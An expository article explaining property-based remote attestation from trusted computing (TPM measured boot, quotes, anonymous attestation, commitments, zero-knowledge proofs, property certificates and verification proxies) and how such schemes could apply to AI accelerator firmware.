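# Property-based attestation protocols from trusted computing and their use on AI accelerators

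## What a security chip reports and why some owners want to report less

Remote attestation lets one computer prove to another, over a network, what software it has loaded. The proof comes from a trusted component inside the attesting machine, which in ordinary computers is usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM is a security chip that follows specifications from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium. More than a billion devices include the consortium's technologies, according to its *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026).

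A TPM identifies software by its hash, a short fixed-length value computed from a file of any size. Two different files practically never share a hash, so a list of hashes shows exactly what a machine has loaded. In binary attestation, the device sends this list to the verifier, the party that requests and checks the report. A device's configuration is the firmware and software it has loaded.

Property-based attestation is an alternative that researchers began to develop in 2004. It convinces the verifier that a machine has some property, such as running firmware that an auditor has approved, without revealing which firmware it runs. A property is a statement about how a device behaves, and many configurations can satisfy the same one. Researchers designed the protocols for PCs, but the same choice between reporting hashes and reporting properties arises for AI accelerators, the chips that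 train and run AI models. In these chips, a built-in root of trust performs the TPM's function.

### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages, and each stage loads the next. In measured boot, each stage also hashes the next one before handing over control and sends the hash, called a measurement, to the TPM. *Property Attestation* (Poritz, Schunter and colleagues, 2004) describes this chain on a PC. A small boot block in the BIOS, the machine's built-in firmware, starts the chain by measuring itself. The BIOS measures the boot loader and the firmware on add-in cards, and the boot loader measures the operating system. The operating system measures the other components it loads and, if it supports doing so, the applications.

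The TPM keeps these measurements in platform configuration registers. A TPM has between eight and twenty-four of them, as Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, explain, and each has room for a single hash. No software can write a value of its choice into a register. It can only "extend" the register, an operation in which the TPM joins the old value to the new measurement, hashes the two together and stores the result:

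new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means concatenation. If a register starts at zero and the machine loads two programs with measurements *a* and *b*, the register ends at H(H(0 ‖ *a*) ‖ *b*). Loading them in the opposite order gives a different value. A malicious program that runs third can extend the register again, but it cannot remove its own measurement, because that would require reversing the hash function. Only a restart clears the register, and it also puts the trusted first stage back in control.

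One register may combine dozens or even thousands of measurements, and a verifier can't recover them from its final value alone. The host, meaning the rest of the attesting machine, keeps an event log that lists every measurement in order. The verifier does not trust the host, but the log needs no protection because the verifier recomputes the chain of hashes from it and compares the result with the register. Any altered, missing or reordered line produces a mismatch. Early firmware always runs in the same sequence, so it has one known good value and the verifier may not need the log. Operating systems load files in an unpredictable order, so there may never be one good value, and the verifier has to check the log line by line.

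Measured boot guarantees that bad code leaves a trace, but does not stop it from running. Nothing measures the first block of code before it runs, so everyone has to take that block on trust. Fedorkow and colleagues stress that the TPM and its supplier cannot vouch for that block.

### The quote

The report that a verifier receives is a quote, and the exchange runs as follows.

1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, the nonce, and sends it to the host together with a list of the registers it wants to see.
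2. The host passes the request to the TPM.
3. The TPM packages the register contents with the nonce and signs the package with its attestation key. The private half of that key never leaves the chip.
4. The host returns the signed quote, the event log and a certificate showing that the attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, recomputes the registers from the log, and compares the log entries with reference values, the hashes that a manufacturer or other authority has published for its software.

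Without the nonce, a host could save a quote from before an infection and send it again afterward. The TPM signs each quote inside the chip, so a compromised operating system can suppress a quote but cannot rewrite it. A compromised host could also forward the nonce to a second, healthy machine and present that machine's quote as its own. Fedorkow and colleagues prevent this by having the manufacturer certify both an identity key and the attestation key for the same serial number, so the verifier can see that they belong to one device.

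In TPM 2.0, the signed structure contains more than the registers and nonce. *TPM2 Quote* also lists the name of the signing key, clock information with counts of resets and restarts, and a firmware version number. The register contents appear as a single digest. The extra fields matter for any design meant to hide a configuration, because a verifier might recognise a machine from its clock and counters even if it learned nothing from the register values.

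A valid quote describes the machine as it started. *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (Sadeghi and Stüble, 2004) pointed out that an attacker could exploit a bug in the running operating system, or alter memory swapped out to disk, without changing the registers. *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, 2006) added that on the TPM platforms of the time, an attacker could observe or modify the traffic between the processor and the TPM. Every protocol that starts from a TPM's measurements has these weaknesses, whether or not it discloses the measurements.

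### The complaints of 2004

Sadeghi and Stüble worked at Ruhr University Bochum, and Poritz and colleagues worked at IBM's research laboratory in Zurich. The two groups' criticisms of binary attestation overlap a good deal.

Both groups objected to how much the chip's report discloses. A verifier who wants to know whether a machine protects its data also learns every product and version on it. Poritz and colleagues considered this information irrelevant and thought it probably helps to identify the owner. Sadeghi and Stüble added that it saves an attacker the trouble of analysing the target. Some two decades later, Fedorkow and colleagues wrote about routers and firewalls, where they see little personal information at stake. They still note that administrators may want to keep attestation records confidential, because software versions point to known vulnerabilities.

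A verifier that can see which products a machine runs can also reject machines because of those products. Sadeghi and Stüble considered a company that sells digital content and wants assurance about its customers' machines. In practice, the company would approve a few mainstream configurations rather than examine every operating system at every patch level, so Linux or OpenOffice would be excluded even though no one had found them insecure. They also imagined content providers and large software vendors colluding to exclude rivals, though they granted that most complaints about trusted computing were speculative. The argument is more persuasive without collusion, because it then requires only that the verifier has limited time. Banks at the time already wrote software for a single operating system, and Sadeghi and Stüble argued that attestation would leave customers no way around such a restriction.

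The verifier also has to know every acceptable hash. Chen and colleagues observed that the number of configurations grows exponentially with patches, compiler options and software versions. Ten components with three acceptable versions each give 3^10, or 59,049, configurations. With the event log, a verifier can check each line separately and needs only thirty reference values, but it has to see the whole log. This method also assumes that no component is safe in one combination and unsafe in another.

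Each patch changes a measurement, so the verifier has to update its list. Patches cause more trouble with sealing, a TPM function that encrypts data so that the chip releases it only under a stated configuration. After a patch, the configuration no longer matches and the owner loses access to the data. Restoring a backup on another computer fails for the same reason, even if that computer meets all the same requirements. Sadeghi and Stüble warned that a vendor could exploit sealing, for example to prevent OpenOffice from opening Word documents.

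Chen and colleagues added the objection that a matching hash shows which program is running but does not imply that the machine is secure. Someone still has to find out whether that program does what the verifier needs.

Poritz and colleagues conceded that binary attestation can be practical and efficient where configurations are few and stable. Their example is a company that manages its own network and keeps its devices on one configuration or a handful. The verifier there may already know what every machine runs, so privacy and openness may not be at issue. Fedorkow and colleagues designed their procedure for this setting and say that it is for applications that do not need to preserve privacy. A fleet of identical accelerators on a few firmware releases would also have few configurations, and the argument for hiding them would have to be that an outside verifier should not learn them.

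### Eight requirements for an ideal scheme

Sadeghi and Stüble imagined an ideal trusted component that could work out for itself which properties a configuration has. They set eight requirements for it:

1. Security: the component attests only configurations that someone has certified.
2. Accountability: the participants can detect misbehaviour by the third party they all have to trust.
3. Revocability: that third party can withdraw trust from particular versions or implementations of the security chip, for instance after someone breaks one.
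4. Non-discrimination: verifiers can neither favour particular configurations nor learn anything about the one in use.
5. Unlinkability: verifiers cannot tell that two attestations came from the same machine.
6. Availability: sealed data stays accessible after a change of configuration that leaves the properties as they were.
7. Privacy: users control which property their machine attests.
8. Low complexity: any additions to the trusted hardware stay simple and cheap.

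Non-discrimination addresses the complaints about disclosure and exclusion, and availability addresses the one about sealed data. Nothing on the list removes the work of judging configurations. Sadeghi and Stüble acknowledged that determining a configuration's properties automatically is difficult, if not impossible, in practice. They therefore gave the task to a third party, which evaluates configurations and signs property certificates stating that a given configuration has a given property. The third party then keeps the long list of hashes that the verifier would otherwise need.

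Not every buyer will want all eight. Unlinkability suits a consumer who deals with a shop, but an inspector who has to count machines must be able to tell when two reports come from the same machine.

### Hiding which device is speaking

Work on unlinkability has a separate history from the effort to hide configurations, though the two are easy to confuse. If a TPM signed every quote with one permanent key, any two verifiers could compare quotes and track the machine. The first TPM specifications therefore let a chip have many attestation keys, and relied on a Privacy Certification Authority to certify that each key belonged to a genuine TPM. The authority could link all of a machine's keys, so the machine would lose its anonymity if the authority colluded with a verifier or its records leaked.

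Brickell, Camenisch and Chen (2004), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, removed that authority from the transactions. In direct anonymous attestation (DAA), an issuer signs the chip's secret once. The chip then proves to each verifier that it has this signature, without revealing the signature or the secret. The verifier learns that it is dealing with a genuine TPM but cannot tell which one, and nobody, including the issuer, can remove the anonymity later. If the user and verifier agree on a pseudonym, the verifier can recognise the same chip on its next visit. If someone extracts a chip's secret and publishes it, verifiers can detect signatures made with it.

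DAA hides which chip signed a report but leaves the report's contents unchanged. Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID, a group signature scheme for the protected memory regions that Intel calls SGX enclaves, is an example. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes how a processor signs as an unnamed member of a group, while the quote it signs contains the exact measurement of the application. Sadeghi and Stüble, and also Chen and colleagues, call the anonymity of DAA "completely orthogonal" to their own goals. In practice, however, the two affect each other. Poritz and colleagues noted that the configuration in a quote limits the anonymity that DAA provides, and a machine with an unusual set of software is easy to recognise whatever key it signs with.

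A designer can therefore decide separately whether to reveal the serial number and whether to reveal the software. Fedorkow and colleagues reveal both, while Chen and colleagues show how to hide both. A regulator might reasonably want the serial number revealed and the firmware hidden, which calls for property-based attestation without DAA. A present-day PC may also lack DAA. According to the change history in the Trusted Computing Group's *PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025), revision 1.05 made the algorithm optional, along with TPM2_Commit, a command it depends on.

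### Commitments

To prove something about a configuration without showing it, a prover first needs to commit to it. A commitment is a value that fixes a secret number, so the prover cannot change it later, without revealing the number to anyone else.

An ordinary hash would make a poor envelope here. Firmware releases are public and few, so a verifier could hash each one and see which matches. The commitment has to mix in randomness. Chen and colleagues use a scheme by Pedersen, which works with whole numbers modulo a large prime *P*, that is, with remainders after division by *P*. Two public numbers *g* and *h* generate the same group, of prime order *Q*, which means that their powers run through the same *Q* values and then repeat. To commit to a configuration *m*, the prover picks a random *r* below *Q* and computes

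C = g^m × h^r mod P

A toy group shows the arithmetic. Take the modulus 23 and the order 11, with *g* = 2 and *h* = 3. Let the number 5 stand for the configuration, and let the random number be *r* = 4. Then 2^5 = 32, which leaves 9, and 3^4 = 81, which leaves 12. Their product is 108, so

C = 2^5 × 3^4 mod 23 = 16

A verifier who receives 16 learns nothing about whether the configuration is 5, because each of the eleven possible configurations gives 16 when combined with exactly one random number. Configuration 6, for example, gives 16 with random number 8. These random numbers are all equally likely, so no amount of computing power can help the verifier identify the configuration. Cryptographers call this property perfect hiding.

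The same fact would let a prover commit to 5 and later claim 6, but only if the prover could find the matching random number, which requires knowing which power of *h* equals *g*. The numbers in the toy group are far too small to prevent this, since trying a few powers shows that 3^7 leaves a remainder of 2. Chen and colleagues specify a modulus of 1,632 bits, for which finding the exponent, known as the discrete logarithm problem, is beyond practical computation. The commitment then binds the prover, provided whoever chose *g* and *h* did not keep the exponent and pass it on.

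### Zero-knowledge proofs and the Fiat–Shamir step

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The simplest useful statement about a commitment is that the prover knows the numbers inside it. For the commitment C = 16 from above, proving this takes three messages and a check.

1. The prover picks two random masks, say 3 and 2, and sends T = 2^3 × 3^2 mod 23 = 3.
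2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say *c* = 2.
3. The prover adds *c* times each secret to the corresponding mask, modulo 11. The first answer is 3 + 2 × 5 = 13, which leaves 2. The second is 2 + 2 × 4 = 10.
4. The verifier checks that 2^2 × 3^10 equals T × C^2 modulo 23. Both sides come to 9.

The proof is convincing because anyone who can answer two challenges for the same T can compute the secrets, and so knows them. Suppose the prover could also answer the challenge *c* = 5, with 6 and 0. The first answer has changed by 4 and the challenge by 3, and the only number that gives 4 when multiplied by 3 modulo 11 is 5, the configuration. The same division on the second answer recovers the other secret, 4. A prover who doesn't know the secrets can prepare for at most one challenge, and so succeeds one time in eleven here. With 160-bit challenges, the length that Chen and colleagues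 use, the chance of success is negligible.

The verifier learns nothing beyond this because anyone could produce a record of the conversation that looks real without knowing the secrets. They would pick the challenge and the two answers at random, then compute the T that satisfies the check. A real record therefore cannot contain information about the secrets. This assumes that the verifier picks the challenge at random.

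The live conversation is convincing because T comes before the challenge. Fiat and Shamir found a way to keep that order without a conversation. The prover computes the challenge itself, as the hash of T together with everything else that the proof concerns. A cheating prover cannot work backwards from a known challenge, because any change to T changes the hash. In the protocol of Chen and colleagues, the hash covers the public keys and parameters, the property at issue, the commitment, the opening values of the proof, and two nonces, one from the verifier and one from the TPM. The proof becomes a single message that works like a signature, and the verifier's nonce keeps the host from reusing an old proof. The assurance is somewhat weaker, because the security proofs of both DAA and the protocol of Chen and colleagues hold in the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as if it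 returned truly random values.

A host can commit to any number, so knowing the committed number is not evidence about the machine. The protocol must therefore tie the commitment to what the TPM measured, and then to a configuration with the required property.

DAA and the protocol of Chen and colleagues depend on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms and factoring the numbers behind RSA, and a large quantum computer could do both. It would let a prover open a Pedersen commitment to any configuration, although the commitment would still hide the original configuration, because hiding doesn't depend on limits to computing power. The latest edition of the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library*, version 185 of March 2026, adds attestation keys for ML-DSA, a signature algorithm that should resist quantum computers. This protects ordinary quotes, but the privacy protocols of the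 2000s would need new mathematics.

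## Deciding who certifies that a configuration has a property

A verifier that never sees a configuration must rely on someone or something else to judge it. Chen and colleagues distinguish three ways to judge one: controlling the code while it runs, analysing the code, and delegating the judgement to a third party.

In code control, a trusted part of the system restricts what the rest can do. SELinux, a set of access controls in the Linux kernel, can block a forbidden action whichever program attempts it. The machine attests SELinux and the policy it enforces, so the verifier can ignore the programs that run under them. The verifier still has to recognise the kernel's hash and understand the policy, so code control shortens the list of hashes but does not remove it.

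Code analysis derives the property from the program itself. With proof-carrying code, for example, a developer supplies a program and a mathematical proof that it obeys a stated rule. The receiving machine checks the proof, which is much easier than finding one. But someone first has to write the rule formally. Sadeghi and Stüble regarded proof-carrying code as a long-term hope, because in 2004 even the content providers who wanted assurances could not formally specify them.

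### Analysis by a trusted virtual machine

In *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) built a working example of code analysis by modifying a Java virtual machine, a program that executes portable code instead of the processor's native instructions. Portable code is easier to analyse because it keeps information about types and program structure. The virtual machine also controls every step of execution, so it can monitor what a program does.

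An attestation in their system runs as follows.

1. The verifier opens a secure channel to an attestation service in the virtual machine, separate from its connection to the application.
2. It sends the service a piece of code that performs the check it wants.
3. The virtual machine runs the check, either before the application starts or while it runs.
4. The service signs the result and returns it.

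Haldar and colleagues tried this on a file-sharing protocol modelled on Gnutella, in which machines accept one another's messages without checking them. An attacker can therefore flood the network with false search results that all point to one victim. The verifier's code checked outgoing messages to confirm that a machine announced only its own network address and offered only files that existed. A run of 5,000 exchanges took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the checks. The checks were simple, and network delay accounted for most of the time.

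Their other application was a volunteer project that searches for large prime numbers. The server sent test programs to measure each computer's speed and the accuracy of its floating-point arithmetic, then used the results to decide what work to assign. A list of software hashes could not have supplied this information, because the same program gave different results on different hardware.

The verifier still has to use binary attestation, checking the hashes of the virtual machine, its libraries and all the software beneath them, because an attacker who could alter the virtual machine, or replace one of its standard libraries with a weaker version, could make it sign anything. The prototype had no trusted hardware, so its chain of certificates began at the operating system. Haldar and colleagues acknowledged that few existing analyses tested for properties relevant to a remote server.

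This method suits applications better than firmware. Haldar and colleagues considered native code too low-level for their kind of analysis, and accelerator firmware is normally native code. Firmware is also one of the layers that a virtual machine would depend on. The method also creates a privacy risk, because a verifier could send a "check" whose real purpose is to identify the software. The local machine's security policy can limit what a check may do, but someone has to write that policy.

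Bechtold judged in *Property-based Remote Attestation* that Sadeghi and Stüble's proposal would be easier to implement than this one and would suit more applications. Chen and colleagues also chose delegation for their protocol.

### What a property certificate contains

In delegation, the certificate issuer evaluates a configuration and signs a pair of values, one for the configuration and one for the property. Chen and colleagues represent each as a 160-bit number, *cs* for the configuration and *ps* for the property. The certificate consists of three further numbers, *A*, *e* and *v*, that satisfy

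Z = A^e × R₀^cs × R₁^ps × S^v mod n

The issuer publishes *Z*, *R₀*, *R₁*, *S* and *n* as its public key. The modulus *n* is the product of two large primes that only the issuer knows.

Small numbers show how this works. Let *n* be 77, with *R₀* = 4, *R₁* = 9, *S* = 16 and *Z* = 25. Let 5 stand for the configuration and 3 for the property. The issuer picks a prime *e* = 13 and a number *v* = 4, then computes *A* = 36. Anyone can check the result:

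36^13 × 4^5 × 9^3 × 16^4 mod 77 = 25

Modulo 77, the four powers are 71, 23, 36 and 9, and their product is 25. To find *A*, the issuer had to take a thirteenth root modulo 77, which is easy for someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11. Chen and colleagues use a 2,048-bit modulus that nobody but the issuer can factor in practice, so only the issuer can produce a valid *A* for a new pair. They chose this unusual kind of signature because its holder can later prove in zero knowledge that they have it.

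The issuer takes no part in the attestation, so it can go offline after publishing its certificates. A machine needs the certificate that matches its configuration. If it downloads only that one, whoever runs the download server can infer the configuration. Downloading the whole set avoids this.

The configuration value has to cover settings as well as code. Sadeghi and Stüble pointed out that a machine's properties depend on the security policy it enforces, even when the enforcement mechanism is trustworthy. If the same firmware can run with its debugging port open or closed, and the security chip doesn't measure that setting, no issuer can honestly certify that the port is closed.

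### Writing a property profile

A word such as "secure" is too vague to certify. Both Bochum papers propose property profiles, which are agreed lists of requirements. These are modeled on the protection profiles of the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. A protection profile describes what a type of product must do without naming any product. Consumers might write a profile for protecting privacy, and content providers might write one for protecting content. A government authority acting as issuer could certify that a configuration complies with privacy law. Shared profiles also prevent people from defining many slightly different properties that each need their own certificates.

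The examples Poritz and colleagues give vary widely in how well they suit a certificate. One is a SuSE Linux edition that evaluators had assessed against a named protection profile. Another is a server farm with a high probability of being available around the clock. An issuer could not determine that probability by examining a configuration, because it depends on staff and power supplies as well as software.

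A possible starting point for data-centre hardware appeared in January 2026, when the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared hardware designs, published a set of security requirements called S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices). *Requirements* (Hummel, 2026) calls for devices to verify firmware signatures before running the firmware, block a return to older versions, and keep debugging features off by default. A root of trust must measure everything that affects security, including settings and whether debugging is on. A profile could adopt these requirements almost directly.

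Other S.O.L.I.D. requirements, such as a documented process for reporting incidents or the removal of unneeded physical connectors, concern the vendor or the circuit board. An issuer would have to certify these for a company or a hardware model, because a firmware hash cannot represent them. Hummel describes the requirements as practical and understandable rather than definite specifications, so two issuers might apply them differently. A profile would need a test for each requirement. For "rollback protection", the test might be whether the device rejects any image whose version number is below the stored minimum.

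A profile can also be so narrow that only one configuration satisfies it, in which case proving the property discloses the configuration. The choice of issuers can cause the same problem. Poritz and colleagues consider a verifier that accepts statements from only one software vendor. Any machine that satisfies this verifier must be running only that vendor's software. They suggest that the machine's owner could refuse to attest to such a verifier.

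### Choosing an issuer

Poritz and colleagues allow three kinds of issuer. Manufacturers can certify their own products, evaluation authorities can certify what they have tested, and owners can certify the code they consider acceptable on their own machines. Each verifier has a trust policy that lists whose signatures it accepts for which statements. For example, a verifier might accept a software distributor's statements about which files belong to a product, but not about whether the product is secure.

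An owner's certificates are useful inside a company, where the verifier and the owner are the same organisation, but they give little assurance to an outsider who suspects the owner. A manufacturer knows its firmware best, but has a commercial reason to approve it. An independent evaluator only partly avoids that conflict if the manufacturer chooses and pays it.

Even an independent evaluation may not cover the file a device runs, because reviewers generally read source code, while a security chip measures the compiled file. If the reviewer compiles the source and gets the same hash, the certificate describes what the device will run. Otherwise, the verifier also has to trust the vendor's claim that the file came from the source the reviewer read.

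### Certifying whole configurations or components

Chen and colleagues attach each certificate to a complete configuration. A device with five components, each in four acceptable versions, has 4^5 = 1,024 configurations, and an issuer might have to certify them all. Poritz and colleagues certify components instead, which takes only 5 × 4 = 20 certificates. Adding a fifth version of one component creates 256 more configurations but requires only one new component certificate.

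The larger numbers apply only if every combination occurs. A vendor that releases firmware only as complete bundles may have four configurations in total, and then certifying each bundle is simpler. This could well be true of accelerators, provided the devices block mixing of components from different bundles.

Component certificates miss faults that arise when components interact. Suppose one component checks the length of each message before passing it to another, which relies on that check. A new version of the first component omits the check because its developers expect the receiver to do it. Each component may pass its own evaluation, yet together they accept a message that overruns the receiver's memory. In *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) report a case from their work as firmware reviewers in which the trust boundary between a device's main system and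 its new trusted execution environment was unclear, and one could be used to exploit the other.

An issuer can reduce this risk without returning to 1,024 evaluations by testing every pair of components. Five components form ten pairs, and each pair has sixteen combinations of versions, so this takes 160 evaluations. It would still miss faults that occur only when three particular versions are combined. Another option, which takes less work, is to write conditions into a component certificate, for instance that it applies only alongside certain versions of the boot loader.

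An unmeasured component can also undermine every certificate for the others. Poritz and colleagues would therefore attest properties only if the machine measures its components all the way up to the applications.

### Liability and public logs

The attesting machine's owner and the verifier both have to trust the issuer to certify only configurations that have the property. Chen and colleagues expected issuers to be liable for intentional misbehaviour but not for weaknesses they fail to detect, as is common practice for safety tests and Common Criteria evaluations. A verifier that relies on a mistaken certificate therefore bears the loss. This limit on liability is understandable, since no evaluator can promise that complex firmware has no undiscovered flaws, and few would accept the work if they were liable for them. But it gives a careless issuer little financial reason to improve, and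 a dishonest issuer can claim to have been careless. A contract could set a middle standard by making the issuer liable if it skips tests that the profile requires.

Sadeghi and Stüble wanted participants to be able to detect an issuer's misbehaviour, and a public log of certificates could help. The log's operator publishes every certificate and chains them together with hashes, much as a TPM extends a register. Anyone who has kept an old value of the chain can recompute it and see whether the operator has altered or removed an earlier entry. Readers also need to compare values with one another, in case the operator shows them different logs.

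Vendors could search such a log for certificates on firmware they never released. Researchers could look for certificates that an issuer signed after a flaw became public, or for two issuers who disagree about the same hash. A log does not reveal a flaw that an honest evaluator overlooked. Finding one takes a second evaluation, usually with access to source code that vendors keep confidential. A verifier willing to pay for that evaluation could require certificates from two independent issuers.

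Logging is hard to combine with property-based attestation because the verifier does not see the certificate and so cannot look it up in the log. A corrupt issuer could sign an extra certificate for a compromised configuration and give it privately to one owner. To rule this out, the machine would have to prove that its certificate is both valid and in the log. An alternative is to publish a list of approved configurations and have the machine prove that its configuration is on the list.

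Sadeghi and Stüble preferred to keep such a list secret. A verifier who can read it could discriminate against a product by rejecting every property whose list includes that product. Accountability and non-discrimination, both among their requirements, therefore conflict. Publication is probably the better choice for a regulator who worries more about a corrupt issuer than about competition between operating systems. Hashes also reveal little about firmware to anyone without a copy of it.

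S.O.L.I.D. says it would be "preferable" for vendors to provide a signing transparency log. The log would record the firmware a vendor has signed, and could expose a secret release. It would not record an issuer's judgements about that firmware.

### Outside review under OCP S.A.F.E.

The Open Compute Project already runs a programme, *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (S.A.F.E., 2023), in which outside reviewers sign reports about specific firmware. It covers processors, accelerators and other data-centre devices, and aims to spare each cloud provider from commissioning its own review of the same product. A review has five main steps.

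1. The device vendor chooses an approved reviewer, and they agree on what the review will cover.
2. The reviewer checks the vendor's threat model, an account of the likely attackers, the ways in and the assets to protect. If the vendor has none, the reviewer writes one.
3. The reviewer examines the design and the source code for the firmware and the device's read-only memory.
4. The vendor fixes the problems, and the reviewer tests the fixes.
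5. The reviewer gives the vendor a detailed confidential report and, if the vendor asks, a signed short-form report for publication.

The programme has three levels of review. In Scope 1, reviewers look for vulnerabilities in the code and architecture, such as passwords written into the firmware or ways around the signature check. In Scope 2, they examine the boundaries between components, where evaluations of single components are weakest. In Scope 3, they test resistance to physical attacks, including attempts to disrupt the chip electrically and extract secrets from its physical emissions. A vendor can combine levels, for example by ordering Scope 3 for a processor's root of trust and Scope 2 for its main cores.

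A technical committee approves the reviewers and weighs their sample reports in its decision. New reviewers serve a probationary year, and later approvals last one to three years. The programme can suspend or remove a reviewer who loses control of a signing key or endorses firmware with built-in credentials. A company may not control the firm that audits it, and reviewers may not have ties to firms that sell exploits. These rules address carelessness more directly than the liability that Chen and colleagues expected, although the vendor still chooses the reviewer.

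The short-form report has much of what a property certificate needs. It is machine-readable, carries an outside reviewer's signature and identifies the firmware by its hash. IOActive, another firm that conducts the reviews, describes the report as a CoRIM object in *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*. CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest) is a format that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is developing for reference values and endorsements, as IETF's *CoRIM* (2026) explains. An earlier draft, IETF's *CoRIM* (2025), allows something close to a property certificate, an endorsement that includes test or certification data about a firmware module, on condition that the device's actual state matches a given description.

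The report lists the vulnerabilities the reviewer found, with a short summary and a severity score for each, but it does not certify that the firmware has a particular property. Microsoft describes the reviewer's signed statement as attesting to the quality of the component, but Kondziela and colleagues stress that a device cannot pass or fail a review. Firmware with a serious unfixed flaw can still have a valid report. S.O.L.I.D. requires vendors to publish a report but does not require the product to be free of vulnerabilities. Each buyer decides which ones it can tolerate.

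Reviews that check S.O.L.I.D. requirements would come closer. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article promoting Keysight's review service, says that S.A.F.E. reviews now check them. If a device misses a requirement, the reviewer documents whether the device is secure despite the gap. However, the October 2024 revision of the S.A.F.E. framework describes a short-form report with findings and scores but no list of satisfied requirements.

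A certificate issuer could fill the gap by publishing a rule, such as certifying a firmware hash if a report covers all three scopes and lists no open vulnerability with a severity score of 7 or more out of 10. The issuer would need more than the public report, because vendors can withhold the whole report or, typically for up to 90 days, findings that take a long time to fix. An issuer that read only the public version could certify that firmware has no serious open flaws when the reviewer knew of one. IOActive notes that vendors can share withheld findings with cloud customers under a confidentiality agreement, and an issuer could demand the same access.

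The issuer would also have to match the hash in the report to the measurements that the device's security chip produces. A report that covers only one of several firmware components can support a component certificate at most. S.A.F.E. calls for a review of every production release, so a device that installs an urgent patch has no certificate until the reviewer has examined the changes. S.A.F.E. also does not call for the special signatures used in Chen and colleagues' protocol, so to use that protocol, the issuer would have to sign each approved pair of configuration and property again with its own key.

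## Letting a trusted intermediary turn measurements into properties

In the simplest design, a trusted intermediary compares a machine's measurements with the property certificates an issuer has signed. It sees the exact measurements but passes on only the properties. Poritz and colleagues call it a verification proxy. The attesting machine treats the proxy like any verifier that uses binary attestation, so the design works with an ordinary TPM and needs no new cryptography.

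### The proxy's protocol

An attestation runs as follows.

1. The verifier sends the proxy a random 160-bit nonce, the public attestation key of the machine it is asking about, and its trust policy, the list of issuers it accepts.
2. The proxy forwards the nonce and the key to the machine over an authenticated channel. The machine checks that the request comes from a proxy it trusts, and its own policy determines whether it continues.
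3. The machine obtains a quote from its TPM.
4. It sends the quote and the event log to the proxy over a confidential channel.
5. The proxy reconstructs the configuration from the quote and log. To identify the components, it can use signed directories, such as a software vendor's list of its products and their hashes.
6. The proxy looks up the property certificates for those components, using only issuers in the trust policy, and works out which properties the machine has.
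7. It signs a message containing the original request and the properties, and sends this to the verifier.
8. The verifier checks the signature and decides whether the properties meet its requirements.

Suppose issuers A and B have both certified a machine's firmware for rollback protection, but only issuer C has certified it for memory isolation. A verifier that accepts A and C learns that the machine has both properties, while one that accepts only B learns only that it has rollback protection.

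The signed answer repeats the request, so the verifier can check that the answer concerns the right machine and trust policy, and can use the nonce to check that it isn't an old one. The proxy may use a different nonce with the machine, since only the proxy has to check that the quote is fresh.

The verifier identifies the machine by its attestation key, so this protocol hides the software but not which machine is attesting.

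The owner has to trust the proxy to keep the measurements secret and to report the properties correctly. The verifier has to trust it only to report correctly. The verifier never sees the quote, so it cannot detect a false report. It must also know the proxy's public key to recognise the proxy's signature. An attacker who controlled the proxy could certify a compromised machine and read the configuration of every machine that uses the proxy.

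### Where the proxy can run

Poritz and colleagues first consider a dedicated machine with its own TPM. They recommend that it store recent copies of the certificates and directories so that it does not have to fetch them for each request. An organisation independent of both sides could run it.

The owner can also run the proxy. In one example, a company's firewall acts as the proxy for its employees' computers, which keeps the measurements inside the company and hides the computers' configurations from outside verifiers. However, the verifier then depends on a machine owned by the party it is checking.

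The proxy can run on the attesting machine itself, so that no outside party receives the measurements. This requires a microkernel, a very small operating system core that can run several operating systems in isolated compartments, each with a virtual TPM. The machine's normal software runs in one compartment and the proxy in another. The microkernel carries messages between them, so the messages need no encryption.

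Wherever the proxy runs, it proves its own integrity by binary attestation. If it used property-based attestation, the verifier would need a second proxy to vouch for the first, a third to vouch for the second, and so on, so the chain has to end with software that the verifier can recognise by its hash. The usual objections to binary attestation matter little here, because a proxy can have a few well-known approved configurations, and nobody needs to hide which one it runs. The proxy signs its answers with its TPM's attestation key or another key that the TPM protects, which ties the answers to the software the verifier has checked. An owner can make the same check before sending any measurements.

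This makes a proxy under the owner's control more credible. The company may own the firewall, but the quote shows whether it runs the approved proxy software. The quote does not rule out a hardware attack by someone with physical access. If the proxy runs on the attesting machine, the verifier checks the proxy's compartment rather than the one with the normal software. The verifier also has to trust the microkernel, since a flaw there could let the normal software alter the proxy after the check.

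### A software service or a smarter chip

Sadeghi and Stüble proposed a similar component called a trusted attestation service. They considered using an online third party to translate between configurations and properties. Online services often have to meet demanding performance requirements, so the two researchers examined a service on the attesting machine, between the TPM and the verifier.

The operating system beneath the service has to be as trustworthy as the service. Sadeghi and Stüble considered the systems of 2004 unsuitable, because an administrator could bypass any protection and an attacker could take over the kernel through a single bug. They argued that a service running on Linux or Windows could not sensibly attest a configuration more trustworthy than its own operating system. They wanted a small security kernel that protects the service's code and data from all other programs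 and gives the verifier a secure path to the service. Their two candidates were PERSEUS, which used a microkernel, and Microsoft's planned Next-Generation Secure Computing Base. Even on such a kernel, software is easier to attack than a tamper-resistant chip, for instance by eavesdropping on the memory bus.

The other proposal puts the check inside the TPM. The TPM receives the requested property, the public key of an issuer that the verifier trusts, a property certificate and the verifier's nonce. It checks the issuer's signature on the certificate, then that the certificate names both the requested property and the configuration in the TPM's registers. If both checks pass, it signs the property and the nonce. This design adds no new trusted party, because both sides have to trust the TPM anyway.

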